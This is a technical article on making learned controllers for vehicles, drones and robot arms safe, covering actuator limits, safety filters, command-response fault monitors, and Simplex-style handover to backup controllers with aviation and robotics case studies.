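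Comfort limits can cause the same problem. They are tighter than physical limits because braking becomes uncomfortable long before the tyres slip. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s², but its designers limit braking to 2 m/s² for comfort. From 20 m/s, it needs 100 metres to stop instead of 33. If a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, a limiter that always enforces the comfort limit causes a collision that the brakes could have prevented.

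Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that the command grids in driving simulators allow a switch from full braking to full throttle in one step. This is a good reason to limit changes in acceleration during ordinary driving. The limits still need an exception for emergencies, and the controller has to be trained to use it.

### When a safety filter needs more than the actuator has

A safety filter is a projection whose feasible set comes from a safety rule instead of the actuator's limits. A common version uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

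$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

so $h$ may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The conflict arises when no command satisfies both this rule and the actuator's limits.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s toward a wall 12 metres away and can brake at up to 6 m/s². The engineer wants it to stay at least one second from the wall and chooses $h = d - v$, with $\gamma = 1$ per second. Then $h = 2$, and the rule requires braking at 8 m/s² or more. The filter has no solution, even though the car needs only 8.3 metres to stop, because the rule doesn't account for the braking limit.

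Putting the braking limit into the function fixes this. With $h = d - v^2/12$, where $v^2/12$ is the stopping distance at 6 m/s², the rule for the braking $b$ becomes

$$b \ge 6\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right)$$

This never exceeds 6 m/s² as long as $h$ is not negative. For the car above, it requires only 3.8 m/s². But the guarantee holds only if the car can actually brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road with 4 m/s² available, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop and has 12, so no filter can stop it in time. The function should have used the lowest braking the engineer expects, although this would slow the car earlier on dry roads. For more complex machines, as Walter and colleagues note, even finding a suitable function is hard.

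It also matters where the actuator's limits enter the calculation. If the filter asks for 8 m/s² and a separate clip then cuts this to 6, the software reports a safe command while the car does something else. The limits therefore belong in the same optimisation as the safety rule, which then either finds a command that satisfies both or reveals that none exists. For the second case, the engineer can let the safety rule give way by an amount $s$ at a heavy cost:

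$$\min_{u,\,s\ge 0}\ \lVert u - \hat u\rVert^2 + \rho s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -\gamma h - s,\quad u \in U(x)$$

With a large enough $\rho$, the car in the example brakes at essentially its full 6 m/s² instead of receiving no command. Relaxing the actuator's limit would be pointless, since the brakes can't exceed it. The software should record every $s$ above zero, because a positive $s$ means the filter is no longer enforcing its original safety rule.

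## Detecting that an actuator is not responding as expected

All the limiters and filters in the previous section rely on the actuator to carry out feasible commands. If a servo jams, a wire breaks or a propeller loses a blade during a mission, the actuator no longer does this, but the commands still pass every check because they stay within their limits. A command-response monitor looks for such faults by comparing the actuator's response with the expected response.

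### From the command to the alarm

The monitor repeats four steps at every reading:

1. Predict the response $\hat y$ from the commands sent so far, using the delay and time constant from the step tests.
2. Subtract the measured response $y$. The difference is the residual.
3. Compare the size of the residual with a threshold $\theta$.
4. Raise an alarm if the residual has stayed above the threshold for the whole persistence time $P$.

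Suppose the command to an actuator jumps from 0 to 10 units. The delay is 0.1 seconds, the time constant 0.3 seconds, the threshold 2 units and the persistence time 0.2 seconds. From 0.1 seconds onwards, the prediction is

$$\hat y(t) = 10\left(1 - e^{-(t-0.1)/0.3}\right)$$

If the actuator is stuck at zero, the residual equals the prediction. It passes the 2-unit threshold at 0.17 seconds, and the alarm follows at 0.37 seconds. If the actuator has lost half its strength, the residual is half the prediction and grows more slowly. If it has lost 15%, the residual levels off at 1.5 units and never reaches the threshold.

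| Strength lost | Residual passes 2 units | Alarm | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (stuck) | 0.17 s | 0.37 s | 7 m |
| 50% | 0.25 s | 0.45 s | 9 m |
| 25% | 0.58 s | 0.78 s | 16 m |
| 15% | Never | Never | No alarm |

The threshold mostly determines the smallest fault the monitor can detect, and the persistence time mostly determines how soon it detects a large one. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 units delays the alarm for the stuck actuator by only 0.04 seconds, but it raises the largest undetected loss from 20% to 30%. Each extra 0.1 seconds of persistence delays every alarm by the same amount, or 2 metres of travel at this speed.

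These percentages apply only to a 10-unit command. With a 4-unit command, the residual of a half-strength actuator never exceeds 2 units, and with a command below 2 units even a stuck actuator causes no alarm. If a control surface jams in its neutral position during straight flight, the monitor can't detect the fault until the next turn.

### Infeasible commands that look like faults

Now suppose the actuator is healthy but can move at most 5 units per second, and the monitor's model includes only the delay and the lag. After 0.5 seconds, the actuator has moved for 0.4 seconds and covered 2 units, while the model predicts 7.4. The monitor raises its alarm at 0.38 seconds, about 0.02 seconds later than for the stuck actuator, so the time of the alarm doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

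A learned controller that often commands large jumps would set off this monitor repeatedly. The team could stop the alarms by raising the threshold to about 5.7 units, the largest residual that the healthy actuator produces on this step. But the monitor would then also fail to detect an actuator that had lost more than half its strength.

The monitor's model therefore has to include the measured limits. The equation for the simulated thruster, with its delay, lag and rate limit, works here as well. A healthy actuator then produces a residual near zero, but the monitor takes longer to detect real faults. The prediction now rises at only 5 units per second, so the alarm for the stuck actuator comes at 0.70 seconds instead of 0.37, after 14 metres of travel. The alarm for the half-strength actuator comes at 1.1 seconds. Slower detection is hard to avoid, because a healthy actuator would also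 have barely moved in the first few tenths of a second.

The model should use the measured values, without the safety margins subtracted for the controller. The invented thruster had a measured rate limit of 2.0 per second, and the limit used for commands was 1.7. A monitor that predicts 1.7 would accept a thruster that had slowed by 15% as healthy. The threshold should allow for the uncertainty instead. The monitor must also base its prediction on the command actually sent. If the network outputs 1.30 and the limiter sends 0.92, a prediction based on 1.30 includes an error of 0.38 that the thruster did not cause.

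Sometimes the engineer can avoid modelling the limit. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has a check for unexpected loss of altitude. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a commanded climb never raises the reference altitude above the highest altitude the drone has reached. The check therefore isn't triggered by a drone that climbs more slowly than commanded, or by one that can't climb but doesn't sink. A different check has to detect motors that are too weak for a climb.

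Stops on industrial robot arms are similarly ambiguous. On Universal Robots arms, a joint that fails to follow its path can trigger a stop with the code C153. Universal Robots' *C153 Position deviates from path* attributes this to a collision or a wrong setting, and recommends checking the payload, centre of gravity and acceleration. Universal Robots' *Preventive actions for error code “C153 Protective Stop”* also lists high accelerations with sudden changes of direction, and running the robot close to its performance limit. In these last two cases, the arm may be working properly but unable to perform the motion its program commands.

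Learned controllers are especially likely to cause such stops because they often stream new targets to the arm many times a second. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* warns that jerky targets from external control can push the calculated joint torques past the safety system's limits, and names noisy sensors and communication jitter as causes. A network that passes sensor noise on to its commands would have the same effect.

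The number of stops helps separate the two explanations. A further code appears after more than 50 protective stops on one joint within 8 hours. Universal Robots' *CODE 163* says that this indicates either an error in the application or a hardware failure in the joint, and that the joint needs repair if the motions cause no collisions and the settings are correct. For a learned controller, the engineer can also replay a slow, smooth motion well within the limits, a test the manual doesn't mention. If the joint follows the motion, the commands are the more likely cause.

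Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020) describes a protective stop as the robot controller's response to a detected fault. The company says an application that has these stops daily is wrongly designed, and it prohibits resetting them automatically. The prohibition matters for reinforcement learning on real arms, where it's tempting to let a script clear the stop and start the next attempt.

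### Separate alerts for reaching a limit

If the software knows the limit, it can report an infeasible command directly instead of waiting for the residual to grow. Several driver-assistance systems do this for steering. According to Tessie's *APP_w040_autopilotAngleSaturated*, a third-party listing of a Tesla alert, Autopilot disengages and the car sounds a chime when Autopilot requests a larger steering angle than the car permits at its current speed. The alert clears by itself within seconds, which makes sense because nothing is broken.

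Other makers describe the condition by its result. Nissan says in the 2025 Qashqai manual that the steering assist sounds a double chime and goes into standby when a corner is too tight for the car to stay in its lane. Mazda's *Steering Assist Limit Warning* describes a sound and a display of the lane line on the side where the system is reaching its limit. The driver can't tell from either warning whether the request was too large or the steering too weak, but has to take the wheel in both cases. An engineer who reads the log afterwards needs to know which of the two happened.

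openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that runs on cars from many makers. Qodo's *Testing Lateral Control Saturation Behavior in openpilot*, a third-party summary, describes an automated test of how its steering control behaves at the limit. The test covers three kinds of control: a conventional feedback controller on a Honda, torque commands on a Toyota and angle commands on a Nissan. They need separate tests because different quantities saturate. With angle commands, the software can compare the requested and the actual angle directly. With torque commands, the same torque produces different angles at different speeds and on different roads, so the software needs a model of the car before it can say that the steering responded too little.

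A simple alert measures how long the command has been at its limit while the car still turns less than requested. This condition must last for a set time before the alert triggers, because a controller may briefly reach the limit in ordinary driving.

### False alarms

Noise in the measured response sometimes pushes the residual over the threshold when nothing is wrong. Suppose this happens in 1% of readings. At 20 readings a second, a persistence time of 0.2 seconds requires four crossings in a row. If the readings are independent, the probability that any given four are all above the threshold is

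$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$$

or one in 100 million. With 1.7 million readings a day, that still means a false alarm about every 58 days of continuous operation, and about every five days on a robot with twelve such joints.

Real noise is correlated, because a gust, a wave or a vibration lasts longer than one reading. Suppose 1% of readings are still above the threshold, but each crossing has a 50% chance of being followed by another:

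| Noise | Average time between false alarms, four readings | Average time between false alarms, eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58 days | 16 million years |
| Each crossing followed by another half the time | 80 seconds | 21 minutes |

Doubling the persistence time nearly eliminates false alarms in the first row but reduces them only by a factor of 16 in the second. The engineer should therefore choose the persistence time from recordings of healthy operation rather than by multiplying probabilities. For its check for a failed forward propeller, for example, PX4 tells operators to examine logs of normal flights, including those in the strongest wind they fly in, and to make sure that the alarm conditions hold simultaneously for much less than the persistence time.

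Noise also affects how the monitor responds to real faults. In the first example, the actuator that had lost 15% of its strength never tripped the monitor, but that calculation assumed noise-free signals. If normally distributed noise pushes 1% of a healthy actuator's readings over the threshold, it pushes about 26% of the weakened actuator's readings over it while the command stays at 10 units. Even with independent noise, four crossings in a row would then occur about every 15 seconds. Noise can also delay a justified alarm, because a single reading below the threshold resets the timer. Letting the timer count down during such readings, instead of resetting it, shortens this delay but makes false alarms more frequent.

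A second, slower monitor is a better way to find small losses. Averaging 100 independent readings (five seconds of data) reduces the noise to a tenth. The threshold could then drop from 2 units to 0.5, low enough to find any loss above 5% on a 10-unit command. Model errors then become the main problem, since a prediction that is 6% too high looks the same as an actuator that is 6% too weak.

The fault can also be in the sensor. In the forum thread *Missing ESC Telemetry Amp Data Causing Motor Failure Warning*, a PX4 user got a motor-failure warning at take-off, which disappeared when they disconnected the telemetry from the motor electronics. The electronics sent data without current readings, which the user suspected caused the warning. A monitor should distinguish a missing current reading from a reading of zero, because zero looks like a dead motor.

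### What position, current and motion can each separate

The response $y$ in the monitor can be the actuator's position or speed, the current its motor draws, or the motion of the whole vehicle. Each shows different faults:

| Condition | Position or speed of the actuator | Motor current | Motion of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed servo | Doesn't change | High | Too little |
| Broken wire to the motor | Doesn't change | Zero | Too little |
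| Lost propeller | Shaft still turns | Low | Too little |
| Healthy actuator at its limit | Matches a model with the limit | Normal for that speed | Less than commanded |
| Healthy actuator, strong headwind | Normal | Normal or high | Too little |

Vehicle motion, in the last column, is almost the same in every row, so it can show that something is wrong but not what caused it. It is the quantity that matters for safety, but it is also the last to change, because the vehicle's mass takes time to accelerate. Position measurements can distinguish a jam from a lost propeller but not from a broken wire. Current measurements can distinguish all three faults, but only if the engineer knows how much current to expect.

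PX4 uses all three kinds of measurement. Its main check for a failed motor uses current, as reported by the electronic speed controller (ESC), the circuit that drives each motor. In May 2026, PX4's developers simplified this check. As ttechnick (2026), in *feat(failure_detector): unite motorfailure offsets*, explains, it now assumes that the current rises in a straight line with the command and allows the same deviation in both directions:

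$$|I - c\,u| > I_{\text{off}}$$

Here $I$ is the measured current, $u$ the command between 0 and 1, $c$ the expected current at full command and $I_{\text{off}}$ the allowed deviation. Current far below the value expected for the command suggests a lost propeller or a dead motor, and current far above it suggests a seized bearing or a rubbing blade.

Suppose $c$ is 40 amperes and the allowed deviation is 10. A dead motor draws no current, so the check can detect it only when the command is above 25%. A motor that draws 30% too little current is detectable only above 83%. The straight line also fits real motors poorly at low commands, because they have a dead zone in which little current flows. If that zone extends to 15% of the command, a healthy motor at 15% draws nothing while the model predicts 6 amperes, which uses up more than half of the allowed deviation. ttechnick acknowledges that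 the model can't represent this, and says the second threshold was dropped because even one is difficult to estimate reliably.

An older version of the check, described in *Failure Detector失控检测*, a repost of PX4's earlier parameter list, ran only above 20% throttle, looked only for too little current, and by default acted after 100 milliseconds. Guidone (2026), an intern at the drone company Auterion, has announced a talk on a newer method that learns each motor's expected behaviour, with tools to calibrate it from flight data. This method might remove both the dead-zone error and the manual tuning, but if it learns from a motor that is already weak, it could treat the weakness as normal.

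PX4 has several checks that compare a command with a response, including these four:

| Check | What it compares | Threshold | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed motor | Motor current and the current expected for the command | Set for each airframe | Set for each airframe |
| Motor not spinning after arming | Reported motor speed and zero | Any speed above zero | No evaluation until 50% of the spool-up time, decision at 80% |
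| Failed forward propeller | Forward speed and commanded speed, while the throttle is above 40% by default | Set by the operator | Set by the operator |
| Tilt error | Actual and commanded tilt | Set in degrees | 1 second by default |

The second check solves the idle-actuator problem by testing every commanded motor on the ground. It needs no model of the delay because it waits for half of the spool-up time before checking the motors' response. Its weakness is again missing data, since a healthy motor looks stuck if its ESC reports no speed.

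The forward-propeller check is for drones that hover on lift rotors and have a separate propeller for forward flight. PX4's 40% throttle threshold is about 80% of the 49% maximum that the default settings allow this propeller while hovering. Because the check relies on vehicle motion, a working propeller that can't overcome a strong headwind may trip it. According to the documentation, the operator can test the check by flying at a safe altitude, stopping the propeller through software, and looking in the log to see whether the throttle rose and the speed fell enough to cross both thresholds. A similar test is worth doing for any monitor, because a threshold that never causes a false alarm may also miss real failures.

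A detected fault can also disappear from the measurements once the system reacts to it. If the autopilot stops a failed motor, the command drops to zero, so the expected current is zero and the residual vanishes. PX4's *Motor Failure Recovery* explains that the current check therefore latches, so the motor stays flagged until someone disarms the drone. A separate check for ESCs that stop reporting clears when the data returns. By default, PX4 only warns about a failed motor, and the operator has to choose any stronger reaction in advance.

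### Faults that the controller hides

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally reduces the effect of a fault on the system, which makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose an actuator has lost 30% of its strength and a controller that uses feedback wants a response of 10 units. The controller raises the command to 14.3, which brings the response to 10, so a monitor that compares the wanted and actual responses would measure no difference.

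A monitor that predicts from the command still finds this fault, because the prediction is 14.3 units and the measurement is 10, which leaves a residual of 4.3. The monitor therefore needs the command itself, not only the goal. In the 2013 paper's helicopter experiments, the researchers simulated a weakened actuator by altering the command on its way to the helicopter, while the detector received the controller's original command.

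Compensation also uses up the actuator's reserve. If the largest possible command is 15 units, the weakened actuator can deliver at most 10.5, and it's already delivering 10. The vehicle moves normally until a gust or an obstacle requires 12. In *Control Allocation Issue After Motor Failure on a Y6 Coaxial Drone*, a PX4 user describes a six-rotor drone on which a propeller cut the cable to one motor. The drone came down almost level before tipping over, but the logged command to the dead motor was at its limit. A command that stays at its limit while the others don't is therefore a useful warning sign, even when the actuator's response isn't measured.

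A learned controller can hide a fault in the same way, even if it was not designed to. When Batista and colleagues halved the command to one of their boat's thrusters, the boat still passed over 14 of 15 targets. Its success rate would hardly have revealed the fault, but its calculated effort per metre rose by 61%.

Some controllers are designed to adapt. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) describes an aircraft with more control surfaces than it needs, and software that divides each manoeuvre among them. In one test, the rudder stuck at a fixed angle 1.5 seconds into the run. The difference between the predicted and measured accelerations grew until it crossed a threshold, and the software then updated its model of the aircraft. After a short transient, the healthy surfaces compensated for the rudder and the aircraft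 followed its commands again.

Adapting the model helps the aircraft fly, but it can hide the fault from a monitor that uses the same model. Once the model describes an aircraft with a stuck rudder, its predictions match the measurements and the residual shrinks, even though the rudder is still stuck. The monitor therefore needs its own fixed model of the healthy aircraft. The software should also record that it has adapted, and by how much.

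A neural network controller may have no model to inspect. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) adds a second network to a robot hand's trained controller. For each joint, this network receives the gap between the commanded and measured positions, the latest change in that gap and the latest change in position. It then adds a bounded correction to the original controller's output. The second network has an internal memory and receives no diagnosis, so it can compensate for a faulty joint without anyone learning which joint is faulty. But a conventional monitor can use the same gap, and since the original controller doesn't change, the engineer can log the size of the correction separately. A correction that stays near its bound suggests that the hand has little capacity left to compensate.

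The usual score for fault-recovery methods doesn't measure whether a fault remains detectable. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) tests an add-on controller on simulated walking and running tasks with weakened actuators, extra damping or extra friction. The faults are unlabelled, and the score is the total reward after the fault begins. A controller that compensates perfectly would get the highest score even if it ran the remaining actuators at their limits.

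Other methods output a diagnosis. *FT-WBC* (2026), a controller for a legged robot with an arm, includes a network that uses a five-step history to estimate the probability of a fault in each of twelve leg joints. The network learns from simulated faults, with each joint labeled 1 if faulty and 0 if healthy. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a similar network and also gives it a history, because a single reading can't always identify a failed actuator.

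These estimates can replace the residual in the third step of the monitor, but they still need a threshold and a persistence time. The history also has to be long enough for the actuator. At 50 readings a second, five steps cover 0.1 seconds, which is the entire delay of the actuator in the first example, so a stuck joint and a healthy one would look the same after a new command. If the training simulator lacks a rate limit that the real joints have, every healthy joint in the training data responds quickly, and the network will probably report a healthy joint as faulty whenever a large command makes the joint slow.

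## Stopping the controller and handing over

After the monitor raises an alarm, leaving the learned controller in charge can be the worst option, because a controller that uses feedback increases its command when the platform doesn't respond. For example, a control surface might jam at 2 degrees just as the controller commands 3. The aircraft doesn't turn enough, so the controller raises its command by 5 degrees per second and reaches the 20-degree limit after 3.4 seconds. If the surface then comes free and moves at 60 degrees per second, it reaches full deflection in 0.3 seconds, although the aircraft originally needed only one more degree. Stopping the controller after 0.7 seconds would have left the command at 6.5 degrees.

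A fault can also corrupt what the controller has learned about the machine. Suppose an adaptive controller estimates an actuator's strength by dividing the response by the command. If a slipping coupling passes on only a fifth of the motion, the controller learns to multiply its commands by five. When the coupling grips again, the controller is still multiplying by five, so a 3-degree correction becomes 15 degrees.

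### Choices after a trip

A trip is an automatic disengagement of the controller. Something still has to command the actuators afterwards, and each option is safe only in some states:

| Action | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the last command | The machine is moving steadily and needs no correction for several seconds | It is turning or balancing, or the last command was already wrong |
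| Reduce the controller's authority (the share of the command range it may use) | Small commands keep the machine stable | It needs large commands to stay upright or avoid something |
| Switch to a backup controller | The backup can recover from the present state with the actuators that still work | The switch comes too late, or the backup needs the broken actuator |
| Bring the machine to rest | It is stable at rest, in a place where it can stay | It is in the air, in mid-step or in a fast lane |
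| Hand over to a person | The person is watching and has working controls and enough time | The person has only a second or two |

A wheeled robot on a level floor can stop by cutting its power. If its brakes engage when the power is lost and slow it at 2 m/s², it stops from 1 m/s within 25 centimetres. A drone that cuts its power 50 metres up falls for 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at about 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Holding the last command suits an aircraft in straight flight, but an aircraft turning at 1.7 degrees per second would turn a further 17 degrees in ten seconds.

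People need time to take over. In NASA's 2019 trial, pilots took an average of 2.9 seconds to respond to a first advisory, even though the ground station had already filled in the manoeuvre. So it is usually better to let a backup controller steady the machine before handing over to a person.

### A separate monitor and switch

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues introduced, combines a learned controller, a backup controller simple enough to check thoroughly, and a decision module that selects which controller's commands reach the actuators. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) assigns safety and stability in path tracking to the backup controller and decision module, and performance to the learned controller.

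Aviation calls this kind of arrangement run-time assurance and has a standard for it. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers it as an alternative to showing at design time that a complex function is safe. A safety monitor watches the function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function works incorrectly or drives the aircraft toward an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. ASTM's examples include a machine-learning autopilot and an adaptive neural-network flight controller.

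The main advantage of handing over is that the team doesn't have to prove anything about the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safeguard gets no harder to check as the primary controller grows more complex, and that the team doesn't have to repeat the check when that controller changes, as it would have to with a proof about the network's outputs.

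However, the guarantee assumes that the actuators can carry out a fixed set of commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. A broken actuator is such a deviation. The decision module therefore needs the command-response monitor's alarms as well as the vehicle's position and speed.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

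The switch to the backup has to happen while the backup can still guarantee the machine's safety. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the states where it can do so the backup's recoverable region. In the paper's example, a rover's backup brakes as hard as possible, so the rover is in the region as long as its braking distance, $v^2/(2a)$, is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

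Delays make the recoverable region smaller. Suppose the rover has a top speed of 4 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 2.0 metres to stop. If the switch and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it travels another 0.8 metres, and if the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, it can travel 0.4 metres before the next check. The module should therefore switch when an obstacle is 3.2 metres away. The 0.4-metre allowance matches a common technique, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), of shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one time step.

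This check protects against some faults without diagnosing them. If the drive motor sticks at full speed, the rover still triggers the switch at 3.2 metres, and the backup cuts the motor and brakes. But if the brakes have lost half their strength, the rover needs 4.0 metres to stop and has only 2.0 metres left once they respond, so it hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s. The distance check gives no warning of this. The engineer should base the region on the weakest braking consistent with a recent test, because brakes show no residual while they are not in use.

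Even a system that works can leave little margin. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that average rate of descent, a little over three more seconds of delay would have used up the remaining height.

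A monitor that disengages a controller only when the aircraft exceeds a limit can act too late. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes NASA's NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls and kept learning in flight. The network ran on a single processor without redundancy, so the team worried most about a hardover, a sudden and sustained command to one extreme. The first monitor disengaged the network when the aircraft exceeded a limit on a quantity such as normal acceleration. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, it tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

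The team then added a "floating limiter" that acts on the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft's response. It works in four steps:

1. A window surrounds the network's current command, and inside it the command can change as fast as the actuators allow.
2. The window follows the command, but only slowly.
3. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the window. The limiter then holds it to the window's slow rate, starts a timer and tells the network to stop learning.
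4. If this lasts for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengages the network.

For pitch, the window was set to 52 degrees per second squared, and the limit on the whole range was 300. A sudden hardover could therefore use at most about a sixth of that range before disengagement. In the same simulated hardover, acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. Halting the learning also keeps the network from adapting to a response that the limiter has altered.

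Experiments on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, stay within a smaller envelope inside the F-16's own. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that this leaves room for a safety pilot to recover the aircraft. The Air Current reports that the safety system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told the outlet that after the system takes over, "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. This delay is to be expected because the aircraft has momentum, and the smaller envelope makes it tolerable.

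Learned controllers first flew the aircraft in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from simulation, which are a good reason to have a system on board that can stop the controller and hand over control. In 2023 the aircraft flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to use their disengagement switch during the dogfights.

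That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The programme made 21 test flights. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, a clean record would show only that pilots needed the switch on fewer than about 13% of flights. The statement also covers only the pilots' switch, not how often the automatic system tripped. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could cover the distance in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot could hardly have been the main protection.

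### Transferring control without a jolt

A sudden change of controller can itself make an aircraft lurch or a legged robot stumble. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the switch with a weighted sum of the two controllers' commands. In its simplest form,

$$u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{learned}} + w\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

where $w$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. In the original Simplex design it jumps. Gradual blending suits a case where both commands are reasonable, but it prolongs a bad one. If the learned controller commands +20 degrees, the backup wants −5, and $w$ rises over one second, the blended command has the wrong sign for the first 0.8 seconds.

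After an actuator fault, it is safer to start from the actuator's measured position $y_0$ and leave the learned command out:

$$u(t) = u_{\text{backup}}(t) + \big(y_0 - u_{\text{backup}}(0)\big)\,e^{-t/T_b}$$

For the surface that jammed at 2 degrees, with the backup commanding −5 and $T_b$ set to 0.2 seconds, the command starts at 2 and has the same sign as the backup's command after 0.07 seconds. If the surface comes free during the transfer, the command will be close to its position. The backup should also run in the background before the trip, with any integral term adjusted to match the commands actually sent, or it too will start with windup.

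The method in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* continuously blends the main commands with those of a backup controller instead of waiting for a trip. On the X-62A, it completed all 14 test points in a week of flying, including deliberate attempts by the pilot to break the limits. The pilot supplied the main commands in these flights, so they don't show how the method copes with a network that changes its output many times a second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues for a plain switch when computing power is scarce, because blended designs are hard to certify and safety filters tend to chatter. It adds that how well a switch works is limited by how well the backup's recoverable region is described.

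The NF-15B's pilot required that a disengagement change the acceleration by at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight. In one simulator evaluation without faults, the sideways change never exceeded 0.08 g and the vertical change was zero. However, disengaging a healthy network is the easy case, and the hardover caused a change much closer to the limits.

### Latching and re-engagement

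After a trip, the software must decide whether the learned controller may ever return. The classic Simplex design never gives control back. This is simple and safe, but it can end a mission over a momentary problem. If control instead returned as soon as the trip condition cleared, the rover's learned controller could resume at 3.3 metres from the obstacle, drive forward and trip again at the next check.

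Phan and colleagues avoid this by requiring more than the absence of a trip before returning control. Their rover's learned controller gets control back only when the rover is well clear of the switching boundary. In two other case studies, an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the software simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if no trip occurs in the simulation. They found that the exact distance or number of steps made little difference.

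Neither condition is enough after an actuator fault, because the simulation assumes the machine has no faults, and a machine with a broken actuator can still be at a safe distance from every obstacle. The alarm should stay latched until the actuator has passed a test. A sensible test is to repeat the small step and the full reversal from the measurement record, under load, and compare the results with the recorded values. Before the learned controller resumes, the software should also reset the controller's memory and replace its stored previous commands with the ones actually sent. If nobody can explain the trip, a person should decide whether the controller resumes. Universal Robots similarly prohibits automatic resets of protective stops.

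How a controller was trained affects how often it will trip again. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a pendulum in two ways. In one, the backup replaced every unrecoverable command and the training algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the bad command with a large penalty attached, and the backup then ended the attempt safely. In tests from 1,000 random starting states, controllers trained the first way issued an unrecoverable command in every run, and those trained the second way never did. A controller that never learned from the consequences of its worst commands will presumably keep issuing them after it is re-engaged.

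### Stopping or adapting after a fault

Some engineers would rather let the controller adapt than stop it. An aircraft with a jammed tail surface can't stop in midair, and its backup controller may fly it badly if the designers assumed that every surface works. The boat with one weakened thruster still reached nearly all its targets without any diagnosis of the fault. But adaptation changes the controller when the engineers know least about the machine, and it produces a controller that nobody has tested.

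NASA tried adaptation in flight on the NF-15B. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe tests in which software froze the left stabilator, a tail surface that helps control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching moment and an unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. These are their ratings for precise tracking:

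| Left stabilator | Network | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Off | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen at its trim position | Off | 5, later 3 | 4 |
| Frozen at its trim position | On | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° from trim | Off | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen 2° from trim | On | 2 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° from trim | Off | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen 4° from trim | On | 3 | 4 in both |

The network brought no consistent improvement. In one case it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and pilot A found the aircraft more responsive. But pilot B twice got into a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other. The largest improvement in the table, from 5 to 3, came with the network off, after pilot A had practiced more with the fault.

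Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight, which fed roll signals into the pitch commands. Increasing another weight would have restored a normal roll response, but that weight hardly changed. The team had set the network to ignore errors below a threshold so that it wouldn't keep adapting to small ones, and the errors during the oscillation were below that threshold. A lower threshold might have let the network correct the problem, at the risk of making it too sensitive. Ratings from only two pilots are too few to establish how often adaptation helps, but they show that it can reduce one problem and create another in the same flight.

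The X-15 accident of 15 November 1967 shows what can happen when an adaptive controller stays engaged after the pilot switches to manual control. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft, and the third one built had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. The MH-96 was not a neural network, but it automatically adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system, and instruments and controls began to malfunction. Two minutes later the pilot, Major Michael Adams, switched to manual control with a second stick. The evidence suggests that he forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96.

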